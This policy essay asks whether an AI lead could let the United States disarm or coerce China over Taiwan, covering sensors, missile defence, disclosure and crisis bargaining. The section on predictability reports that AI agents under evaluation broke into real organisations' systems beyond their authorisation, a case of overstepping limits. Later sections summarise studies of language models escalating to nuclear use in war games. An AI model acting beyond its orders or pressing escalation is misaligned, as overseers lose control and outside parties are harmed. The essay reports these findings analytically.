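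China's nuclear forces would be easiest to attack in peacetime, when, as Pimpale points out, the mobile launchers sit in known garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. But that is also when an American president would have the least reason to risk nuclear war. A war over Taiwan would probably follow weeks of tension, in which China could disperse its launchers, send more submarines to sea and fit warheads to missiles. AI that can find hidden weapons therefore matters most in a crisis, when China would be hiding them as well as it could.

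### Submarines

AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this with 80,000 Hours. In the most favourable case for detection Winter-Levy could construct, AI would merge data from sonar, from detectors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites used to look for faint wakes. Underwater drones would patrol the areas these sensors miss.

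Pimpale puts more weight on satellites. Under some conditions, radar can detect a submarine's wake on the surface, and in clear weather, lasers of certain frequencies can detect a submarine up to 200 metres deep. Both methods give only occasional sightings, so he thinks drones would have to follow each submarine continuously.

Winter-Levy doubts that any of this would work well enough. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and submarines are getting quieter as the ocean gets noisier. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other. China could jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keep its real submarines near its coast, where it can guard them with its own sensors. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

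The OpenAI thought experiment, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, challenges forecasts like Stefanick's. At that speed, 20 years of ordinary progress would take two. As an example of how this might happen, Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could help chemists find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Superconducting magnetic detectors are extremely sensitive but need intense cooling, so such materials would make them much easier to use at sea. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough of this kind.

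However, the United States would also have to build thousands of sensors and place them in the ocean, some of them in waters that China patrols. By the logic of Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup in research would do much less to speed up this work. China could also find and remove the sensors.

A temporary advantage has some precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

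A breakthrough in finding submarines might also hurt the United States more than China if both countries got the new sensors. The United States keeps more than half its deployed warheads on submarines, while China keeps about 12 per cent of its stockpile there.

### Mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding the trucks that carry China's missiles. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide plenty of pictures for training a model. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area that an attacker would have to search and bombard.

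The area in which a mobile launcher could be found depends on how long it goes unseen. A launcher that can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If satellites and AI cut the time unseen to ten minutes, the area would shrink to about 140 square kilometres. It would be smaller still if the launcher kept to roads. But doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area, and faster driving is one of several countermeasures listed by Winter-Levy and Lalwani that need no advanced technology.

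They also mention covering roads with nets, hiding launchers under bridges and in tunnels, and using decoy vehicles. Two convincing decoys for each of China's 132 launchers would give an attacker 396 targets. In a crisis China could also attack the satellites themselves, though that might provoke the strike it feared. Pimpale agrees that a defender could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Kristensen and colleagues think that with launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles.

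That judgement is about present technology, and a constellation of radar satellites with good software would weaken it. But the software would have to detect deception on the first attempt. RAND's warning that AI may help hiders more than people assume also applies here, because AI could plan the decoys' routes and radio traffic to mimic those of real launchers.

### Command systems and launch on warning

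Instead of targeting the weapons, an attacker could try to block the order to retaliate. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect every nuclear power to protect its own network with backup links and different kinds of software. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

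Winter-Levy thinks AI would most plausibly make a difference through hacking, which is also the hardest route for outsiders to judge. AISI's tests showed that models can break into simulated networks that have no active defenders, which is much easier than cutting off a nuclear command's communications. An attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because China might take the rehearsal for the start of a war. The attacker would also have to keep its access secret until the attack. Winter-Levy expects success would at best delay retaliation, giving the attacker more time to find submarines and launchers.

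Such a delay could matter more against China than against the United States. Only the Central Military Commission can order a Chinese launch, and most warheads would first have to travel from storage to the missiles. Cutting communications between Beijing and the depots could therefore delay retaliation. China could reduce this danger by keeping more missiles armed, or by arranging for retaliation without orders. Each British missile submarine, for example, carries a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Such arrangements weaken control over the weapons in peacetime.

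Launch on warning would protect the missiles in the silos in another way, because China would fire them before the attack arrived. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards this policy and had about five early-warning satellites by early 2025. It also reports that Chinese missile forces practise launching on warning. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the exercises and new silos do not prove a formal change of policy. China may only want the option of launching quickly in a crisis.

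Pimpale thinks an attacker could defeat launch on warning by striking before leaders can respond. A submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and he estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response. China could decide in advance what would count as sufficient warning to launch. That would make retaliation more certain, but also make a false alarm more likely to start a nuclear war.

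### Missile defence and Golden Dome

American interceptors would have to stop only the part of China's arsenal that survived a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against ICBMs, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Sankaran and Fetter explain that it built them mainly with North Korea in mind. Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to about 96 per cent, but would use up all 44 interceptors on 11 warheads.

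That may be generous. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that a study by the American Physical Society, a professional body for physicists, found no proof that any missile defense system developed so far would work against a realistic attack. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed and pointed to recent successful tests.

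The 44 interceptors are meant to hit warheads in space, halfway through their flight. A light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow it down. Suppose China launched 30 warheads with nine convincing decoys each, and the United States had enough interceptors to attack 100 of the 300 objects. If it had to choose targets at random, about 20 warheads would get through even with no misses. AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on Chinese decoys. Winter-Levy expects China to hide that data and perhaps to stage misleading missile tests.

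Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoys by hitting a missile in its first few minutes, while its engines are still burning. But they circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach the missile in time. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about AI and nuclear deterrence, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

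The essay cites no source for the number, which comes from a July 2003 APS study. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) reported that the physicists found it would take at least 1,600 interceptors to protect the continental United States, excluding Alaska, from one solid-fuel North Korean ICBM, using technical assumptions they called "extremely optimistic". The Hwasong-18 did not fly until 2023, so the 2003 study cannot have been about it. But the American Physical Society (2025) based its own model of the Hwasong-18, with engines that burn for 170 seconds, on the solid-fuel missile in the 2003 study. The claim is therefore a reasonable use of an old estimate, but it should be stated with its assumptions.

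The number of interceptors needed grows with the number of missiles launched from one area at the same time. If 1,600 interceptors are just enough to stop one missile, stopping 30 would require 48,000. Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000, which at that ratio could stop about 60. That would be enough for a few dozen missiles that survived a first strike, but not for the 120 silos in China's Yumen field if they were all loaded and China launched on warning. Missiles with faster-burning engines would require even more interceptors.

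President Trump ordered a new missile defence programme, soon known as Golden Dome, in January 2025, a week after taking office. The Atlantic Council's *First We Will Defend the Homeland* (2025) describes the policy until then as defending against North Korean missiles and relying on deterrence for China's and Russia's. In May 2025 Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and be ready in about three years. Congress identified close to $24 billion to begin work in fiscal year 2026, including on interceptors or sensors in space, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026). In June 2026 the United States still had only the 44 older interceptors, according to Pimpale.

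Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that a space-based system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat and the design, at an upfront cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. They think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Winter-Levy mentioned a much higher cost, about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a defence that might stop North Korea's ICBMs but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Some of the difference arises because the estimates cover different systems and periods.

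Countries can also go around missile defences. In 2021 China tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world before releasing a glider. Such a weapon could approach the United States from a direction that American radars don't watch closely. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo for attacking coastal cities, and interceptors designed for ICBMs would be useless against it. A country that feared for its deterrent could also try to smuggle weapons into its rival's territory in advance.

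### If thirty warheads survive

Suppose China has 600 warheads and an American strike destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving 30. China launches all 30, and American defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that none arrives is 0.9 to the thirtieth power, or about 4 per cent. If the defences have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that none arrives rises to about 74 per cent.

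| Warheads before the strike | Share destroyed | Warheads left | Chance none arrives, 90% interception | Chance none arrives, 99% interception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 60 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 600 | 95% | 30 | 4% | 74% |
| 600 | 99% | 6 | 53% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

The missile defence that Pimpale proposes would be very valuable if it worked, but to be 95 per cent sure of stopping all 30, the United States would have to intercept each with a probability of about 99.8 per cent.

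Hiding and dispersing its weapons would help China much more than building extra ones that are just as easy to destroy. If American defences intercepted 90 per cent of the 30 surviving warheads, three would arrive on average. If they intercepted 99 per cent, China would need 300 surviving warheads to expect the same three hits. It could get them by expanding its arsenal to 6,000 warheads and still losing 95 per cent, or by protecting its existing 600 well enough that half survived.

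The example is simplified. China has not deployed all its warheads, and a warhead that survives in a depot is no threat until it is mounted on a working missile. About 120 of the roughly 600 assigned warheads are for regional missiles and bombers, which could devastate Guam or Japan but could not reach Chicago. A surprise attack on storage sites and garrisons might therefore leave fewer than 30 usable warheads. But a strike that missed one submarine at sea would leave 12 warheads ready to fire.

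The assumption of independence matters even more. If a new kind of decoy fools one interceptor, it will probably fool them all. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the defences work perfectly and a 10 per cent chance that they fail completely. On average, three of the 30 warheads still arrive, but there is now a 90 per cent chance that none does and a 10 per cent chance that all of them do. A president would be risking dozens of cities on the engineers having found every shared fault in a system never tested against a real attack.

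How much retaliation is unacceptable is a political question. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between scholars and the US government. Most of the scholars think that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons achieves little if the rest can ruin the attacker, while the government has long held that losing two cities would be far better than losing 20. Reducing the number of surviving warheads could matter to leaders who share the government's view, even without primacy.

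### Cost, building time and China's own AI

Pimpale believes that AI could make a disarming strike feasible in the mid-2030s. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build what the strike required. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount a country must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on weapons. In his example, China can build a missile for $1 million, but the United States needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, stopping a missile would cost a tenth as much as building one.

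His forecast does not quite match his example. He predicts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, which would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The $100,000 interceptor in his example would require a hundredfold reduction. His longer post mentions savings of "orders of magnitude", but he offers evidence only for smaller savings.

That evidence includes the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. The rest, 31 to 51 per cent, was the cost of making and launching their products. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For total costs to fall tenfold, making and launching the products would also have to become roughly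 70 to 80 per cent cheaper.

Pimpale replies that the price of a component includes research and paperwork too. A star tracker, which lets a satellite work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Defence companies also pay extra for regulatory compliance and for staff with security clearances. Savings on these expenses make a tenfold price reduction believable for some equipment, but a hundredfold reduction across 100,000 interceptors, including the rockets to launch them, is much harder to believe.

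The cost argument also assumes that China's costs won't fall. If AI made weapons ten times cheaper for both countries, an interceptor would cost $1 million and a missile $100,000, but the ratio would stay the same. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on a large gap between the two countries' AI, and he is unsure which country will lead by then. He expects the gap to grow once laboratories guard their secrets better and use AI to improve AI. The doubters expect China to keep up well enough to protect its deterrent.

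*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large American lead in AI probably could not overcome China's nuclear deterrent. It treats China's AI industry as the deciding factor, because China could use AI to automate its own factories and keep improving its forces. The paper is less confident about Russia, which has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. On this view, nuclear weapons give a country time, which is useful only if the country can develop its own AI.

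Even if Pimpale's cost estimates are right, construction time is a problem for his argument. American models are currently about six to nine months ahead of China's. If the lead stayed at nine months and the United States took only two years to build the system, China would spend the last 15 months of construction with AI at least as good as what the United States had when it began. If construction took five years, China would have more than four years with such AI. It could use that time to dig tunnels, build decoys and put more warheads on alert. Pimpale thinks the leader would keep overcoming such countermeasures faster than its rival could invent new ones. That may be true of software, but China could dig a new tunnel or hang a net over a road without AI as advanced as America's.

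Secrecy would shorten the time China had to respond, but Pimpale notes that a secret programme would be vulnerable to spies and could not serve as a threat until it became public. Winter-Levy adds that covering the ocean with sensors or filling orbits with interceptors would be visible from the start.

Lalwani also questions whether a president would believe an AI system's finding that it had located every Chinese weapon. Nobody could fully check the finding without attacking, and China would have a strong incentive to plant false evidence. Pimpale's missile defence is supposed to compensate for such mistakes, but nobody could fully test it either.

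Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure of their conclusion if AI improves from below human level to far above it within months. American capabilities might then grow faster than China could adapt, leaving China vulnerable for a time. The danger would be greatest if the advance required no construction, for example if new software could suddenly find mobile launchers in images that American satellites were already collecting. China might not know about the advance. But better image analysis would not give the United States more interceptors.

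## Whether China would see the advantage, believe it and yield

If American software became able to find China's mobile missile launchers in ordinary satellite images, Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing. Keeping the ability secret would preserve the advantage but deter nobody, while announcing it would prompt Chinese crews to hang more nets and dig more tunnels. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will end life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, and an American bomber sets it off days before Moscow planned to announce it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce the same problem with real weapons.

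### Concealing or revealing

Green and Long later concluded in *Conceal or Reveal?* that governments are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate what it does by other means and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it. A government with several ways of doing the same job loses less when a rival learns to block one of them.

A government can also reveal part of a capability. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests showing a rival that a missile can hit ships at a given range while hiding the technical details. He adds that complete secrecy carries a military risk, because a weapon that crews have never practised with may fail in battle. He also cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that late Soviet warships, with missiles and antennas crowded on deck, looked more formidable than American ships that kept better missiles inside the hull.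 AI gives observers even less to look at, since a planning program looks the same on a screen whether or not it works well.

Beijing might suspect that Washington had staged a demonstration. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes a case study of the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of US Army missile defense tests. In the last test, in 1984, an interceptor destroyed a dummy warhead in space. Ten years later, congressional auditors found that the Army had planned to fake a hit in the earlier tests by blowing up the target as the interceptor passed. They concluded that the successful test was genuine, but Chinese analysts who know this history would want more evidence than an American video.

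Cyber weapons seem like poor candidates for disclosure, because the victim can often repair a flaw soon after learning about it. AI might change that by quickly finding new flaws to replace the repaired ones. Suppose American AI agents have 20 separate ways into Chinese military networks. Washington reveals one, and China closes nine more in the search that follows. The agents would replace all ten in two months if they found five a month, but would need ten years if they found one a year. A high rate of discovery would therefore meet Green and Long's condition that the capability can be duplicated. Washington could demonstrate this capability by sending Beijing proof of one flaw, waiting for the repair and then sending proof of another. This would show that the agents could keep getting in, but not that they could keep a network down for the weeks an invasion might last.

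A breakthrough in finding submarines would be much harder to replace. To demonstrate it, Washington could give Beijing a list of where each Chinese missile submarine had been over the previous two months. Beijing would find an accurate list difficult to dismiss, although it might think the information came from a spy rather than a sensor. But China could then keep its submarines closer to home, as Holmes says the Soviet Union did in the Cold War when its missiles gained enough range to be fired from protected home waters and Western navies got better at tracking. By Green and Long's conditions, the United States would probably keep such a breakthrough secret, so it would contribute nothing to deterrence until a war had begun.

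An AI planning system has the opposite problem, because disclosing it would be fairly safe but would give Beijing little reason to be convinced. The United States could modify the software if China found a weakness, and a Chinese staff that planned less far ahead might struggle to counter it. But Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that armies at war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. If the American planner won 70 per cent of evenly matched war games, it would win about 14 out of 20. A planner no better than its opponent would do at least that well by luck about 6 per cent of the time, so Chinese officers would need to watch roughly 20 games to be fairly sure that the American planner was better. They would also be studying its habits as they watched.

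Any disclosure may also help rivals copy the technology, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. The risk is greater while Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones.

### Does superiority make opponents give way?

Even if Beijing believed the United States had an advantage, it might still refuse to yield. The closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons, and political scientists disagree about how to interpret it.

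In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 compellent threats (demands for change backed by military force) made between 1918 and 2001. They found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. They argue that compellent threats work best when the challenger could take what it wants by force, or could punish the target with few consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, though they may still work as deterrents.

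On this explanation, AI could be more useful for coercion than the statistics suggest, because some AI-enabled weapons might be better suited to it than nuclear weapons. A cyberattack on a port would harm the attacker much less than a nuclear strike would, and drones that could control the air and sea around an island might help to seize it. But attacks that do the attacker little harm are often mild, and Beijing might well put up with a month of disrupted ports if the alternative were a public retreat over Taiwan.

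Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion about superiority in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reported that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. He argues that superiority increases a state's resolve, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run a greater risk of one.

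Both studies have weaknesses. *Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins et al.) reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that his result did not hold under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model. It also concluded that he had understated the uncertainty. According to South Asian Voices, an online policy magazine, all 52 pairings come from 20 crises, so they provide much less independent evidence than 52 separate crises would.

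Kroenig in turn criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann in an exchange on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, where he asked which of two nuclear-armed states gets its way in a high-stakes crisis. Comparing threats by nuclear and non-nuclear states since 1918 is a rather indirect way to answer that.

Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides have neglected selection effects, which arise if states that expect to lose avoid crises altogether. Suppose a superior state has 100 disputes. The weaker side gives way before any threat is made in 70 of them, and after a threat in ten of the other 30. A researcher who counts only threats would record a 33 per cent success rate, although the superior state got its way in 80 disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann say their result holds after accounting for possible selection effects, but nobody can observe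 every dispute that a government chose not to start.

If Downes and Glaser are right, a large American lead in AI might matter mainly by discouraging China from starting crises. If China started one despite knowing about the lead, the lead would be a poor predictor of who would back down, because China would already have taken it into account. Neither study gives good reason to expect superiority to make a determined nuclear power obey.

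The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows how hard it is to judge whether nuclear superiority makes an opponent yield. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and Moscow withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But President Kennedy also promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) write that Kennedy concluded at the height of the crisis that nuclear superiority was of no use. They accuse supporters of nuclear superiority of conflating deterrence with compellence.

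### The atomic monopoly and the Berlin blockade

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone that they worked. Stalin still kept his troops in Eastern Europe, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and put more resources into building his own bomb. An AI demonstration is unlikely to be as convincing as the destruction of those two cities.

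In June 1948 Stalin cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, where more than two million people lived under American, British and French protection. In July the United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to bases in Britain. Those planes could not carry atomic bombs, and the Soviets may have known it. Stalin did not lift the blockade until May 1949, after more than 270,000 flights had kept the city supplied through the winter and a Western counter-blockade had hurt East Germany.

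Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument fits most of this history. The atomic monopoly did not compel Stalin to reopen the roads. The airlift defeated the blockade by making it look likely to fail, which is closer to denial. Stalin also failed to compel the Western powers to abandon their plans for a West German state.

Kroenig's data exclude the Berlin blockade because only one side had nuclear weapons, but the blockade gives his theory some support, since the superior power, the United States, kept its position in the city. Soviet forces harassed the transport aircraft but didn't shoot them down, perhaps partly for fear of atomic war. But the United States was cautious too. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, wanted to send an armed convoy to Berlin by road, and Washington refused.

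Someone who expects more from AI could reply that the American atomic monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The size of the stockpile was so secret that even President Truman was not told it until April 1947. In May 1949 a Pentagon committee estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and would not by itself bring surrender. Perhaps thousands of bombs would have changed Stalin's behaviour. But an early lead in AI-enabled weapons could also consist of a few impressive systems, too few to decide a war.

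Weisiger draws a similar lesson from later wars, in which nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. He doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes. A lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq.

### Resolve over Taiwan

A simple model of a crisis shows how resolve and superiority interact. Suppose a government that stands firm runs a risk r of a war that would do it harm D, while backing down would do it harm B. It will stand firm as long as rD is less than B, so the greatest risk it will accept is B/D.

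If, for example, Beijing would lose 50 by backing down over Taiwan and 500 in a nuclear war, it would accept a risk of war of up to 10 per cent. If Washington would lose 10 by backing down and 200 in a war, it would accept only 5 per cent, although a war would hurt it less. Washington could accept more risk than Beijing only if American defences cut its losses in a war to below 100. Kroenig's theory depends on reducing the superior side's losses in a war (D). As long as some of China's nuclear forces would survive an attack, D stays very high for the United States, and the loss from backing down (B) matters more.

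Beijing probably values Taiwan more than Washington does. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980, and American law does not oblige it to fight for the island. But if Washington abandoned Taiwan, Japan and other allies might lose confidence in American protection, and American companies could lose their main supplier of advanced chips.

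B also depends on what Washington asks for, because Chinese leaders would lose much less by not invading than by withdrawing troops who had already landed. American AI is therefore much more likely to deter an invasion than to end one under way, provided Beijing believes it can safely wait.

### Assurance under overwhelming superiority

A threat deters only if the other side expects to be safe if it complies. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. A government deciding whether to trust an American promise has to consider whether later presidents would keep it.

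In the opening example, better defences reduced the value of attacking Taiwan to −10 for Beijing. Suppose waiting is worth zero to Beijing if the United States leaves China alone, but −L if the United States later exploits its advantage. Beijing will prefer to wait only if it thinks the chance of being left alone is high enough to keep its expected loss from waiting below 10.

| American position | Value of attacking now | L, the loss if Washington exploits its advantage | Chance of being left alone that makes waiting better |
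|---|---|---|---|
| Better defence of Taiwan | −10 | 40 | above 75% |
| Much better defence of Taiwan | −30 | 40 | above 25% |
| Much better defence and overwhelming superiority | −30 | 120 | above 75% |

The invented numbers illustrate why the kind of advantage matters. In the second row, a stronger defence makes deterrence less dependent on trust. In the third, the defence is equally strong, but China has much more to fear from the future, so Beijing needs as much trust as it did at the start. It might also trust Washington less, because nothing outside the United States could make such a powerful country keep its word. If L rose to 300, Beijing would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that Washington would leave it alone.

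China would have some protection from the United States as long as it kept its nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Beijing agreed with him, L would stay fairly low. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Beijing might fear that its nuclear forces would soon be vulnerable even if American engineers knew they would not be.

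The safest advantage to display is therefore one that works only in the Taiwan Strait. Mines and short-range drones can sink a landing fleet without threatening Beijing or China's missile submarines. American officials could convince China of a sensing breakthrough by showing it a list of its submarines' positions. But they could not easily do so without also showing that its deterrent was in danger, which might push China towards acting first.

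### Whether AI-enabled forces would be predictable

A deterrent threat includes a promise of restraint, so the forces behind it must act when ordered and only then. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of real organisations without authorisation. OpenAI described its case in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

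Such behaviour would be far more dangerous in a crisis over Taiwan. If an American agent with orders to map a Chinese railway network shut it down instead, Beijing would probably assume that Washington had intended the shutdown. Washington's explanation that the agent had disobeyed orders would sound like an excuse, and if Beijing did believe it, Beijing would learn that Washington could not control its weapons.

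Even rare failures add up when agents do many tasks. If an agent stays within its orders on 99.9 per cent of tasks, 10,000 tasks would produce about ten violations. At 99.999 per cent, the chance of at least one violation would still be about 10 per cent, assuming failures are independent. Most violations would be trivial, but there would be little time in a crisis to tell which ones were.

The incidents bear most directly on cyber agents, which are among the capabilities that American forces could deploy soonest. They are weaker evidence about other AI-enabled weapons. The agents were doing cyber evaluations, which call for hacking skill and persistence, while a missile's guidance software has a much narrower task.

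Unpredictability could make some threats more believable. Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government deters its rival by starting a process that neither side fully controls. Payne, a strategy professor at King's College London, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats may gain credibility when automation reduces human control. But automation that makes retaliation more certain could also make restraint less safe, and a rival that fears losing control of events whatever it does has less reason to hold back.

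### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a larger army and 347 warheads. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played each of the others six times and a copy of themselves once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

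On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a side's choice with a more extreme one and told only that side about the change.

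Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini deliberately chose it and twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum.

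GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority in the games without a deadline, yet lost all four it played against other models. Payne thinks its opponents exploited its reluctance to use its weapons. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. A rival that had seen it play only without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it would play with one.

The game's design probably explains some of the escalation. On each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, and a large enough gain won the game outright. A model that made a concession was therefore likely to lose territory, whereas a real government might gain safety or time by conceding. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to support firm statistical conclusions about every finding.

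Panda and Reddie object to treating such games as evidence about people in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). Analysts run war games to study human judgement, and these games had no human players. Panda and Reddie expect language models to escalate readily because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers making threats far more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and the models learned from those statements too. If Panda and Reddie are right, the simulations provide very little evidence about how Xi Jinping would respond to an American threat, and better evidence about the advice officials might get from a model.

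A larger study found models much more restrained but similarly inconsistent. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country in charge and the wording, and asked every question five times. On the crisis questions, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of these questions. On 24 per cent, the same model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options.

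The two studies differ less than they first appear to. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision independently carried only a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include it. The scoring rules and the pressure of a long contest may account for much of the remaining gap.

The country being advised also mattered. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

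Language can also change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, described a board game that the model could win by destroying an opponent unable to retaliate. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Five of the nine models tested launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent did not test Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues used only English, so neither study shows how a model would advise officials in Beijing.

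All three studies used general-purpose models without the documents, instructions and staff that a model advising the military would have, and newer models may behave differently. Their most useful finding for deterrence is that small changes can alter a model's recommendation. If American officials relied heavily on models' recommendations, China would find it harder to predict their actions. Officials could reduce this problem by asking several models the same question many times, in different words, and trusting the answer less when the responses differ.

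### Conditions for AI-enabled deterrence

AI-enabled deterrence over Taiwan could hold if the following were true.

1. Beijing has noticed the capability. Chinese military journals, exercises or purchases treat a specific American system as an obstacle to an invasion. General alarm about American AI would not be enough, because it might have no effect on Chinese war plans.

2. The capability survives disclosure. Washington gives a team of its own officers everything that China would learn from a demonstration, and a year to respond. If they can restore the invasion's original chance of success, the capability should stay secret and planners should not count on it to deter.

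3. It works under attack. A system that passes 300 independent trials without a failure probably fails less than 1 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. The trials have to include jamming, deception and lost communications.

4. It stays within its orders. To show with the same confidence that an agent exceeds its authority in fewer than one task in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 trials without a violation. Evaluators from outside the company that built the agent should run them.

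5. Washington could carry out the threat and probably would. The missiles are in place, Japan has agreed to the use of its bases, and experienced American officials still choose to fight in war games where China makes nuclear threats.

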